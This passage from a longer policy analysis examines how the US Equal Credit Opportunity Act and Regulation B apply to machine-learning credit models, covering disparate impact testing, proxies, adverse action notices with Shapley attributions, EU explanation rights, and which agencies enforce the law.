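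Still, rapid change is a weak reason for the agencies to drop effective challenge. It is a good reason to keep detailed technical tests out of a document that might last fifteen years, but effective challenge does not depend on any particular technique and is most useful when a bank understands a tool badly. The banks had not asked for the change either. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the White House science office that the principles in the existing guidance should apply to AI, and asked the regulators to clarify how.

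### The promised request for information

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request gathers views before agencies decide whether to act. It imposes no new rules, as The Daily Record (2026) noted in June. The same three agencies and two others had already invited comments in March 2021 on how financial firms used AI and managed its risks, according to Troutman Pepper's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

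The new request has probably not appeared, since the OCC would normally announce a joint request in its *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which list none up to 2 December. Other officials have acted in the meantime. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, according to the same article. Also in September, attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). By October three federal regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand,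 Seers and Wilkes, 2026).

The OCC then published its own framework for examiners on 4 November, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It allows a bank to classify risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions, which could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. That simple agent would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

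Within seven months, a banking regulator went from excluding systems by type to asking what they do. This is close to ECOA's approach and is good evidence for its design, but nobody yet knows whether the framework will change what banks do. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

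Neither document puts any duty on the developer. In SR 26-2 the agencies concede that a vendor might not give a bank the code, data or methodology behind a model, yet they still describe checking the vendor's model as sound practice. A lender in the 1970s could usually check its scorecard against its own loan files. A bank that rents a language model can test the model's answers, but it depends on the developer for almost all information about how the model produced them.

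## How the ban on discrimination applies to a credit-scoring model

For most of ECOA's history, a lender could break the law with a scoring model in two ways. It could build a prohibited basis such as sex into the formula, which is disparate treatment. Or it could leave every prohibited basis out and still refuse far more of one group than another without a good enough reason, which is disparate impact. The CFPB removed the ban on disparate impact, known as the "effects test", from Regulation B in July 2026. Many lenders still have to consider disparate impact because the Fair Housing Act bans it in mortgage lending and some state laws ban it in other loans, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide for lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

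### What a lender may not build into a model

The CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from considering a prohibited basis in any system for judging creditworthiness, with some exceptions, mostly for age and public assistance. A scorecard that gave married applicants ten extra points would break this rule even if married people repaid more often and the lender had no dislike of unmarried people, because it would treat the two groups differently.

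The rule therefore forbids some accurate predictions, and parts of it are very specific. A lender may not use statistics on how likely a category of people is to have children, or discount income merely because it comes from part-time work. It may consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but not whether the listing is in the applicant's name, presumably because a married couple's listing was usually in the husband's. The telephone rule is an early ban on a proxy, a neutral fact that stands in for a prohibited basis. Regulators could ban this proxy by name because they knew about it, but they could hardly do the same for every input to a model that uses hundreds.

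Disparate treatment is easier to rule out in a model than in a person. A loan officer who meets an applicant usually sees the applicant's sex and race, and nobody can prove that the officer ignored them. An examiner can read a model's list of inputs to check whether either is among them. The lender's staff can still discriminate in how they use the model, for instance by overriding low scores only for white applicants.

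A lender that leaves race out of its model can still break the new federal rules, which forbid neutral criteria that act as proxies if the lender designed or applied them with the intention of helping or harming a protected group. This ban would apply to a bank that scored postcodes in order to avoid Black neighbourhoods, but probably not to one whose algorithm picked out the same postcodes by itself because they predicted default. The algorithm has no intentions, and the people who trained it may never have thought about race. The loss of the effects test therefore matters more for models than for loan officers.

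### The three steps of the effects test

The test came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a diploma and intelligence tests without showing that they measured ability to do the job. Lawyers then adapted the reasoning to credit. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes how the burden of argument shifts between the two sides in such a case. The person suing identifies a policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender answers that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would have met that need.

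The usual measure of disparity in a model's decisions is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose a model approves 480 of 1,000 women and 640 of 1,000 men. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.48 ÷ 0.64 = 0.75, where 1 would mean equal rates. Suppose the lender's analysts then find a second model that predicts default just as accurately and has a ratio of 0.85. If it also approved 640 men, it would approve 544 women. Under the effects test, the lender would have trouble defending the first model, because the second meets the same business need with a smaller gap in approval rates.

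People often compare the ratio with a benchmark of 0.8, or four-fifths, which the first model fails and the second passes. The benchmark comes from federal hiring guidelines, and neither ECOA nor Regulation B contains such a number. Kumar and colleagues report that in credit cases, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, since a raw gap in approvals might reflect differences in debts or repayment records.

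The ratio can also hide a large gap when a lender approves almost everyone. If a lender approves 95 per cent of one group and 99 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity, even though the lender refuses members of the first group five times as often.

Lenders usually pass the second step easily. Schmidt and Stephens (2019), who work at BLDS, a consultancy that tests lenders' models for discrimination, write in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* that the models they review nearly always meet the business-need requirement, because banks have already checked that the models predict default. They add that each variable also needs its own reasonable justification. According to Kumar and colleagues, as of 2022 nobody had successfully used disparate impact to challenge traditional credit scores. Lenders could credibly argue that scoring gave minority applicants more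 credit than other methods did.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Most of the practical value of the effects test therefore lies in the third step. With an old scorecard, an analyst looking for an alternative could do little except add or remove variables. Machine learning offers more options, and Schmidt and Stephens describe several. The analyst can change the algorithm's learning settings, which sometimes produces a model with less disparity and about the same accuracy. The analyst can also train a second model to predict each applicant's race or sex from the first model's predictions, then adjust the first until the second becomes less accurate. Or the analyst can have the algorithm penalize disparity during training, so that it accepts an increase only when doing so improves accuracy enough.

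Schmidt and Stephens give the example of a lender choosing between two cut-offs on a credit score. A cut-off of 600 correctly classifies 75 per cent of borrowers as defaulters or non-defaulters and has an adverse impact ratio of 0.65. A cut-off of 700 correctly classifies 73 per cent and has a ratio of 0.79. Schmidt and Stephens think the higher ratio is probably worth the two-point loss in accuracy.

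A lender might object that, among a million borrowers, two percentage points means 20,000 more mistakes, some of them loans that go bad and others refusals of people who would have repaid. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, which NCLC quotes, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. This wording clearly favours the second model in the example where both models are equally accurate, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy, if any, a lender must give up.

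In a formal analysis published in 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas found that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm is unreliable when nobody can compare the models on fresh data, because a model can look fairer and just as accurate on the records used to build it, then do worse on new applicants. They concluded that the law would have to rely partly on a standard of reasonableness. They also found limits on how efficiently a firm can search for alternatives, though these don't make searching pointless. Their findings are a fair defence of the vague wording in the old commentary, but lenders are still left unsure when they have searched enough.

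The same techniques work outside lending. Schmidt and Stephens also apply their framework to employment and insurance, and think it would transfer to other fields. An agency with expertise in these searches could therefore help regulators in several industries, though judging business need would still require knowledge of lending.

### Technical standards for using age

Age is the one prohibited basis for which Regulation B sets statistical standards. In 1976, Congress allowed lenders to use age in a sound scoring system, and the regulation defines "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." The lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. It must develop the system with accepted statistical methods to serve its legitimate business interests, and periodically check that the system still predicts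 repayment. *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act addresses the use of credit scores*, by VantageScore, a company that sells scores, summarizes these requirements as using scientific methods and making sure the model works.

A system that meets these conditions can give points for age, but it must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. If a scorecard gives 30 points to people in their forties and fewer to every other group under 62, those aged 62 or over must get at least 30.

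Some lenders use different scorecards for different ages, which could be a way around this limit because no scorecard contains age as a variable. The official commentary allows one card for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else, and does not treat this as scoring age. If the lender splits applicants into more groups and puts older people in a narrow band of their own, the system does score age, and the lender must ensure that it does not count old age against them.

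The rules on age are stricter for loan officers than for scoring models. In what the regulation calls a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to assess another relevant fact about the applicant. A loan officer may consider whether a borrower's income will continue after retirement until the loan ends, but may not refuse someone for being 60.

The conditions for scoring age are a good example of technical standards in a narrow law. They have lasted well because they describe what a sound model must do without prescribing a type of formula, so a lender could apply them to a neural network.

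But the definition only determines whether a scoring system may consider age, according to *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* from BankersOnline, a trade site for bankers. A lender that ignores age can use a system that doesn't meet the definition. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* says this made credit bureau scores possible. A lender that scored age had to build the system from its own data or validate it against them, while a bureau could sell one score to many lenders as long as it left age out. Requiring models to be statistically sound would be useful for every applicant, but under Regulation B a lender can avoid that requirement by leaving out age.

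### Why removing an input may not remove its influence

The main technical criticism of ECOA's approach is that a model can often infer a forbidden input from permitted ones. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and the lender knows nine facts about each applicant. Each fact is true of 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, and the facts are otherwise unrelated. A guess at an applicant's sex based on one fact would be right 60 per cent of the time. A guess based on the majority of all nine would be right about 73 per cent of the time, and with 51 such facts the figure would be about 93 per cent. Because each fact is only weakly linked to sex, banning the most suspicious ones would not help much.

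Some of these facts are surprisingly ordinary. Brookings' *Credit denial in the age of AI*, by Aaron Klein, describes research on customers of an online shop who asked to buy on credit. Five facts predicted repayment better than a traditional credit score:

- whether the customer used a Mac or a PC
- whether the customer was on a phone, a tablet or a computer
- the time of day
- the customer's email provider
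- whether the email address contained the customer's name

Schmidt and Stephens wrote that the difference in default rates between customers with Apple and Android devices was as large as that between customers with a middling credit score and those at the 80th percentile. Klein wrote that all five facts were correlated with at least one protected class, and that using them in the United States would probably be illegal or at least questionable. Since July 2026, a lender that used them only because they predicted repayment would face much less legal risk under the federal rules.

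Correlation with race does not by itself make a fact an unfair proxy. Income is correlated with race, for example, but lenders have an obvious reason to consider it. Brookings cites a narrower definition from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, under which proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral fact predicts the outcome at least partly because of its correlation with a protected characteristic. A rough check is whether the fact still predicts repayment among people of the same race. If it does not, the lender is in effect scoring race. If it does, but less well, the fact is partly a proxy, and the law has no simple way to separate the predictive power that comes from race from the rest.

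A simulation based on Boston mortgage applications shows that removing race from a model's inputs can do little to reduce disparities in its predictions. The researchers simulated the defaults, matching the overall default rate to published estimates. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants with about fifty variables each, then tested it on 2,000 others. When they removed race, the gaps in predicted default between white, Black and Hispanic applicants hardly changed. Also removing the ten variables most closely correlated with race narrowed the gaps but did not eliminate them.

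The researchers built their data so that race had no direct effect on default, which means the remaining gaps came from differences in other characteristics. The simulation is therefore good evidence that removing race does not equalise outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model was penalising anyone for race. It also can't show how large the gaps are in real lending, because the defaults were simulated.

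Stephanie Kelley and three co-authors used data from an international fintech lender to compare three legal regimes. The first banned the lender from collecting data on gender, the second allowed collection but banned using the data as an input, and the third allowed both collection and use. Banning the use of gender, as the United States does, substantially increased gender discrimination and slightly reduced the lender's profit. If women repay more reliably than men with the same recorded finances, a simple model without gender data will underestimate how likely women are to repay. In the machine-learning models, the harm came mostly from changes in how the lender selected variables and trained the model without gender data.

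In the study, rebalancing the training data between men and women could reduce the discrimination, as could taking gender into account when choosing the model's settings. Both methods require the lender to know or estimate applicants' gender, even if the finished model ignores it. The study covers one lender's data and one characteristic, so its results may not apply to race or to other markets. But it shows that banning an input can hurt the people the ban is meant to protect.

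The same thing could happen with race if a credit score measures some groups badly. Suppose minority borrowers rely more on finance companies, and the score counts loans from these companies against borrowers even when they repay them. A model that included race as an input could learn to give the score less weight for minority borrowers. ECOA forbids this correction because the lender would be treating applicants differently by race.

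### Evidence from algorithmic mortgage lenders

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and two colleagues compared the interest rates that lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers with those of other borrowers. Because rates also depend on risk, the researchers studied mortgages that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default. The lender pays for the guarantee according to a schedule based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same part of the schedule are the same credit risk to the lender, so any difference in their rates must have another cause.

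Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with the same risk. "Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" estimates that this cost them more than $450 million a year across the guaranteed loans and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Lenders that made their decisions by algorithm had gaps similar to those of other lenders on the guaranteed loans, and smaller gaps on some of the insured loans.

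Removing the face-to-face meeting helped in part of the market but did not solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, and an algorithm can learn who those people are. A rule about inputs would miss this pricing if the algorithm never used race. The effects test could cover it, because charging more to a borrower who is no riskier is hard to justify as a judgement of creditworthiness.

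### Testing outcomes instead of inputs

Supporters of outcome testing reply that regulators can repair the law by examining how a model affects different groups. Because a model is a fixed formula, a regulator could test it before any customer received a decision. The regulator would run the formula on a sample of applicants whose race and sex it knew, then compare the results. The lender would not need to collect those data, which is a large advantage because most lenders outside the mortgage market do not have them. Such a test would resemble the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession.

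The choice of sample would matter a great deal. In the Boston simulation, one formula produced similar predictions for the racial groups in one part of the metropolitan area but quite different ones in Suffolk County, which includes the city. A regulator comparing lenders would have to use the same sample for all of them, and would probably have to keep it secret so that lenders could not tune their models to it.

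Outcome testing also avoids the need to identify which variable caused a disparity. In the simulation, ten samples were drawn from the same population, and another algorithm chose from more than eighty variables each time. The chosen variables differed considerably between samples, although the predictions for each racial group looked much the same in the samples compared. This makes it unreliable to blame one variable for a disparity. It also complicates the effects test, under which the person suing must identify the policy that caused the harm. A court could treat the whole model as the policy, but its ruling would then give the lender less guidance on what to change.

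### The objection about quotas

The CFPB made the opposite argument when it removed the effects test. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency said that fear of liability pushes lenders to track results by race and sex and adjust their policies until the disparities shrink. In its view, this encourages lenders to treat similar people differently because of race, which raises constitutional problems. It also said the test might discourage useful new policies and burden the developers and users of AI, which could hold back models that might expand access to credit.

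Opponents of the change replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing their approvals in this way. Some also argued that credit is unlike university admissions, because a loan to one person does not take a place from another. That is true only if the lender can make more loans. If the lender in the earlier example can afford only the 1,120 loans that the first model approved, raising the ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 means approving about 515 women and 605 men, so 35 more women and 35 fewer men get loans.

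Under the effects test, a lender could keep a large disparity in approval rates if it had a good business reason and no better alternative. Choosing between two equally accurate models differs from giving applicants extra points for their race, because each model would apply one formula to everybody. But the lender would still be choosing the model partly because of its effect on racial groups, which the CFPB objects to.

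The agency's worry is more convincing where regulators rely only on a ratio of approval rates. A lender told that 0.8 is safe may aim for 0.8 whether or not its applicants are equally likely to repay. Research summarised by Schmidt and Stephens shows that equal approval rates can conflict with accurate scores. Suppose a model is equally accurate for both sexes in the sense that, of the people it gives a 20 per cent chance of default, 20 per cent of each sex do default. If men are more likely than women to fall into the high-risk range, any single cut-off in that range will refuse a larger share of men. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to use separate cut-offs, which is disparate treatment, or make its predictions less accurate for some applicants. Comparing qualified applicants and looking for equally accurate alternatives avoids most of this problem.

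There is little evidence on whether the effects test held back innovation. In 2017 the CFPB promised Upstart, an online lender, that it would not take action under ECOA over the company's use of education and employment data. According to Schmidt and Stephens, the agency later reported that Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model and produced average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Upstart did this while the effects test was in force, which counts against the idea that the test stopped new models. But Upstart had also asked for the CFPB's promise, which suggests that it took the risk of liability seriously.

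Several lenders and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' demographics to check their models, noting that other laws still required such checks. The agency declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws. A bank that offers both mortgages and credit cards may therefore have to test its mortgage model for disparate impact under one federal law, while no such test applies to its card model under the ECOA regulation.

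## How the duty to give reasons for refusing credit works

A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which states either the reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. Congress added this duty to ECOA in 1976, and the CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B left it in place. It therefore still applies to credit-card and other models that are no longer subject to a federal effects test. Burt singled it out for praise because he thought it taught people how to improve their scores.

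### From application to notice

A lender must give reasons when it refuses a loan. The same duty applies to other adverse actions, which include closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit, according to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). An enquiry can also trigger the duty. For example, a customer might ask whether she could get a mortgage, and the lender might check her record and say it would turn her down because of a bankruptcy. Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender has then refused an application and owes her a notice.

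The lender has 30 days to respond once it has all the information it normally considers. It can refuse an application as incomplete only if it lacks enough data to decide. Once it has enough, it must give the real reason for a refusal, even if a form is still missing. A lender that offers a smaller loan instead can put the offer and the reasons for refusing the original request in one letter.

Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the passing score. If it considers only references from banks, it should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the vaguer "insufficient credit references". It must name every factor that was a principal reason, even one that the applicant might think irrelevant, such as the age of a car.

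The commentary does not fix the number of reasons a lender must give, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also does not prescribe one method for choosing them. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

Many lenders combine a model with human review. If the lender refuses an applicant because of the model's score, the reasons it gives must come from the model. If the applicant passes the model but a loan officer then refuses credit, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer reviews the file and refuses credit, the reasons must come from both. The lender therefore has to record the stage at which it refused the applicant.

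The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice, which has other triggers. One is charging more for credit because of information from certain third parties, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. A lender that used a credit score together with a credit bureau's report must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA.

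### Ranking the reasons on a scorecard

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
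|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Length of file | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 45 | 40 | None |
| Total | 175 | 203 | |

The lender would list credit use, then payment history and perhaps length of file. The applicant scored the fewest points on length of file, but it comes last because people who narrowly pass also score badly on it. Lenders usually automate this listing by giving each factor a reason code, a number linked to a stock phrase for the letter.

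ECOA does not entitle the applicant to know her total of 175, the pass mark or the size of any shortfall. She cannot tell that she lost twice as many points for credit use as for payment history, or that her recent inquiries were better than average. She also cannot tell that the lender would still refuse her if she fixed the main problem, because raising her points for credit use to 60 would bring her total to only 195.

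The lender decides whether a shortfall of three points is worth mentioning. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither the statute nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

The commentary's other method compares the applicant with all applicants. Suppose they average 58 for credit use, 72 for payment history, 52 for length of file and 44 for inquiries. The applicant's shortfalls are now 18, 12, 22 and none, so length of file comes first. A lender that gave only two reasons would name credit use and payment history under the first method, but length of file and credit use under this one. Either letter would be lawful, and lenders had this freedom long before machine learning, even with simple formulas like this one.

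### What changes with machine learning

On a scorecard, each factor has its own points, so the lender can compare factors one at a time. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. For example, heavy credit use might matter a great deal for someone with a short credit history but hardly at all for someone with a long one. With such a model, the lender has no separate points to compare, so it has to use an attribution method, which divides the difference between two scores among the factors.

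A common choice is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the proceeds of cooperation. Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted a version of it to adverse action notices. The lender starts with a reference applicant who would pass and replaces that person's facts with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, recording how much the predicted risk changes at each step. Because the order matters, the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. With two factors, the share of factor 1 is

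share of factor 1 = ½ × (effect when replaced first) + ½ × (effect when replaced second).

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which this averaging produces an unhelpful notice. A short credit history and high credit use add 4 units of risk only when they occur together. Past late payments add 3 units and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Credit history adds nothing if the lender replaces it first, and 4 units if the lender replaces it after credit use. Its share is the average, ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and credit use gets the same.

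| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice giving two reasons based on Shapley values would name late payments and inquiries, while one based on the last column would name credit history and credit use, so the two notices would share no reasons. If the credit bureau had recorded this applicant's credit use wrongly, correcting it would reduce her predicted risk more than removing either problem named in the Shapley notice. But that notice would give her no reason to check the entry.

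Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is not always better. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes the penalty to neither. They conclude that the law does not settle which method to use, and that a lender relying on Shapley values should have to justify that choice.

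The leading reason for a refusal can also depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulation in which one refused applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the leading reason was her late payment. It became her credit use when the comparison was with people who had narrowly passed but had payment histories more like hers, and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average. Her record and the model were the same in both cases, and a lender could plausibly defend either comparison under the commentary.

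In a footnote to its 2022 guidance, the CFPB warned that methods for explaining a model's decisions after they are made only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate these methods. The warning is sensible for methods that estimate, but Sudjianto and Burakov calculated their Shapley values exactly, and the shares added up to the full difference in scores. Validation would catch arithmetic errors, but lenders would still not know which comparison to make. The CFPB could reduce the problem by requiring one method and one reference group, though it would have to accept that any single method works badly for some applicants.

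### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished two complaints about such models in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow how it gets from the facts to a result, even with full access to it. It is nonintuitive if they can follow the rule but cannot see why those facts should predict that result. For example, a rule that refused loans to everyone with an old car would be easy to follow, but most people would still want to know what the car had to do with repayment.

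An adverse action notice helps with inscrutability, because the lender must reduce the model to a few factors. It does much less about nonintuitive rules. The lender must disclose the age of the car but need not say why it matters. The effects test used to fill part of this gap by making lenders justify some of their rules. Selbst and Barocas thought that regulators should also look at how developers built a model and what choices they made, which is more than a short letter to an applicant could contain.

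The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group that takes no position on the matter, published an essay arguing that ECOA needs no new rules for machine learning. Its author points out that ordinary scorecards already use statistics that almost no borrower understands, and that the law has worked for decades anyway. The author thinks regulators should ask whether a model's inputs allow clear reasons, regardless of the type of model. The essay cites an American Express customer whose credit limit fell because other people who used their cards at the same shops had repaid badly. The problem was the strange input, which a simple model could also have used.

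The essay is right that borrowers don't need the mathematics but wrong that the type of model makes no difference. A lender can rank the separate points in a scorecard, but a model with interacting factors has no such points to rank. The author would require each factor to push risk in only one direction, so that improving it never hurts. A simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov shows why this rule is useful. They designed it so that, for some people with new credit files, using slightly more credit lowered the risk of default. A lender could tell such a person that the reason was "credit use", and she would probably respond by using less. But in the example from Shanklin and colleagues, every factor does push risk in only one direction, and the two methods still produce different notices.

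### The CFPB's two circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which explain to other enforcement agencies how it reads the law. In the 2022 circular it wrote that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. A lender may not use an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB in effect derived a limit on technology from a lending law, without having to define AI.

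In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders using the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms not to tick the nearest box if that box did not describe the real reason. A lender whose algorithm turned someone down because of his profession could probably not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason. One that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" was too vague.

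The law firm Covington argued in *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) that the circular conflicted with the law and reflected hostility to new technology. The American Bankers Association complained that the CFPB had not consulted banks, but accepted that banks could not use the form's reasons when those were inaccurate. Covington's charge of conflict is weak on that central point, because lenders already could not simply tick the closest box under the existing commentary on the forms. It is easier to argue that the circular's examples about professions and shopping added detail that the regulation lacked.

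On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It explained that it wanted guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". As NCLC (2025) noted, the agency did not criticise the content of any particular document, and the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary stayed the same. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have the worked examples or an official promise to enforce them.

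The CFPB may have issued newer guidance. Andrew Liput, who runs a mortgage-risk company, wrote in July that it had issued "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as its 2022 circular (Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*). This could be a mistake, because the 2022 circular was numbered 2022-03 and also dates from May. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, an advocacy group, has criticised the OCC's November framework for ignoring the risk to fair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

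### Whether the notice helps people improve their scores

Burt's claim about the notice's purpose had some support. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB quoted a 1983 appeals court decision that described the duty's "twin goals of consumer protection and education". The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected applicants to benefit from learning, for example, that they had moved or changed jobs too recently or had taken on too much debt.

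How useful the notice is depends on the reason given. Someone who learns that the lender counted a debt she has already repaid can dispute the record. Someone with heavy card balances can pay them down, if she has the money. An applicant with a short credit history can do little except wait. As in the scorecard example, even an applicant who fixes the main problem may still be refused, because the notice does not include how far her score fell below the pass mark.

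Some evidence from a related kind of disclosure suggests that personal information about credit can change what people do. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman ran a field experiment, published in 2021, with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Some borrowers received messages that they could look up their FICO score, the most widely used American credit score. They later made fewer late payments, their scores rose, and they were less likely to overestimate their scores in a survey.

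An adverse action notice may not have the same effect. Those borrowers already had loans and saw a number they could track over time, while a refused applicant may get only one letter with a few phrases. To test Burt's claim directly, researchers would have to follow people after a refusal and compare those who received clear reasons with those who received vague ones. The claim is reasonable for some applicants with simple problems, but it gets weaker as models become more complex and the choice of method has more influence on the letter.

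### The European right to an explanation

The European Union gives people a right to an explanation under a general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data in almost every industry. When a firm makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two EU Court of Justice cases, both described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), settled much of what this means for credit.

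The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells people's credit scores to lenders. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role, even though the lender makes the loan. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that built the model, whereas under ECOA it falls on the creditor.

The other case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked the assessment company how it had reached its result. In February 2025 the court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that a company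 could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This is more than ECOA requires, since an American lender need not describe how a factor counted. In the scorecard example, a European explanation might show the applicant that she would have passed with 15 more points for credit use and 10 more for payment history, and what she would have to change to earn them. But she would have to ask for it, whereas an American lender sends its notice within 30 days without being asked. The Austrian customer also had to litigate for years. SmarterArticles reports that several researchers writing in 2026 doubt that the usual technical explanations help people much. It also reports that one group found the most popular methods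 cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong.

European legislators added a narrow law for lending even though a general right was already in force. The general law covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, though the court has read that word broadly. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to an explanation whenever automated processing is involved in assessing their creditworthiness. They can also ask for a human to intervene and for a review of the decision, neither of which ECOA offers.

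Colorado will go beyond ECOA in a different way from 1 January 2027, when banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. An applicant could then find an error in the bureau's record of their credit use even if the lender's attribution method had left credit use out of the notice.

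## How violations are found, who enforces the law, and what it achieved

A refused applicant cannot learn from an adverse action notice how the lender treated similar applicants. Finding discrimination usually takes someone who can compare many files, such as a bank examiner, a government lawyer or the lender's own staff.

### Who enforces ECOA

The CFPB writes Regulation B, but Congress divided the enforcement of ECOA among many bodies, mostly by type of lender.

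| Enforcer | Creditors it covers | How it usually finds violations |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, and many non-bank lenders | Examinations, complaints and mortgage data |
| Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and National Credit Union Administration | Smaller banks and credit unions | Examinations |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Lenders that are not banks, thrifts or federal credit unions, such as car dealers | Investigations |
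| Justice Department | Any creditor with a pattern or practice of discrimination | Referrals from other agencies and its own investigations |
| State attorneys general | Lenders doing business in the state | Complaints and investigations |
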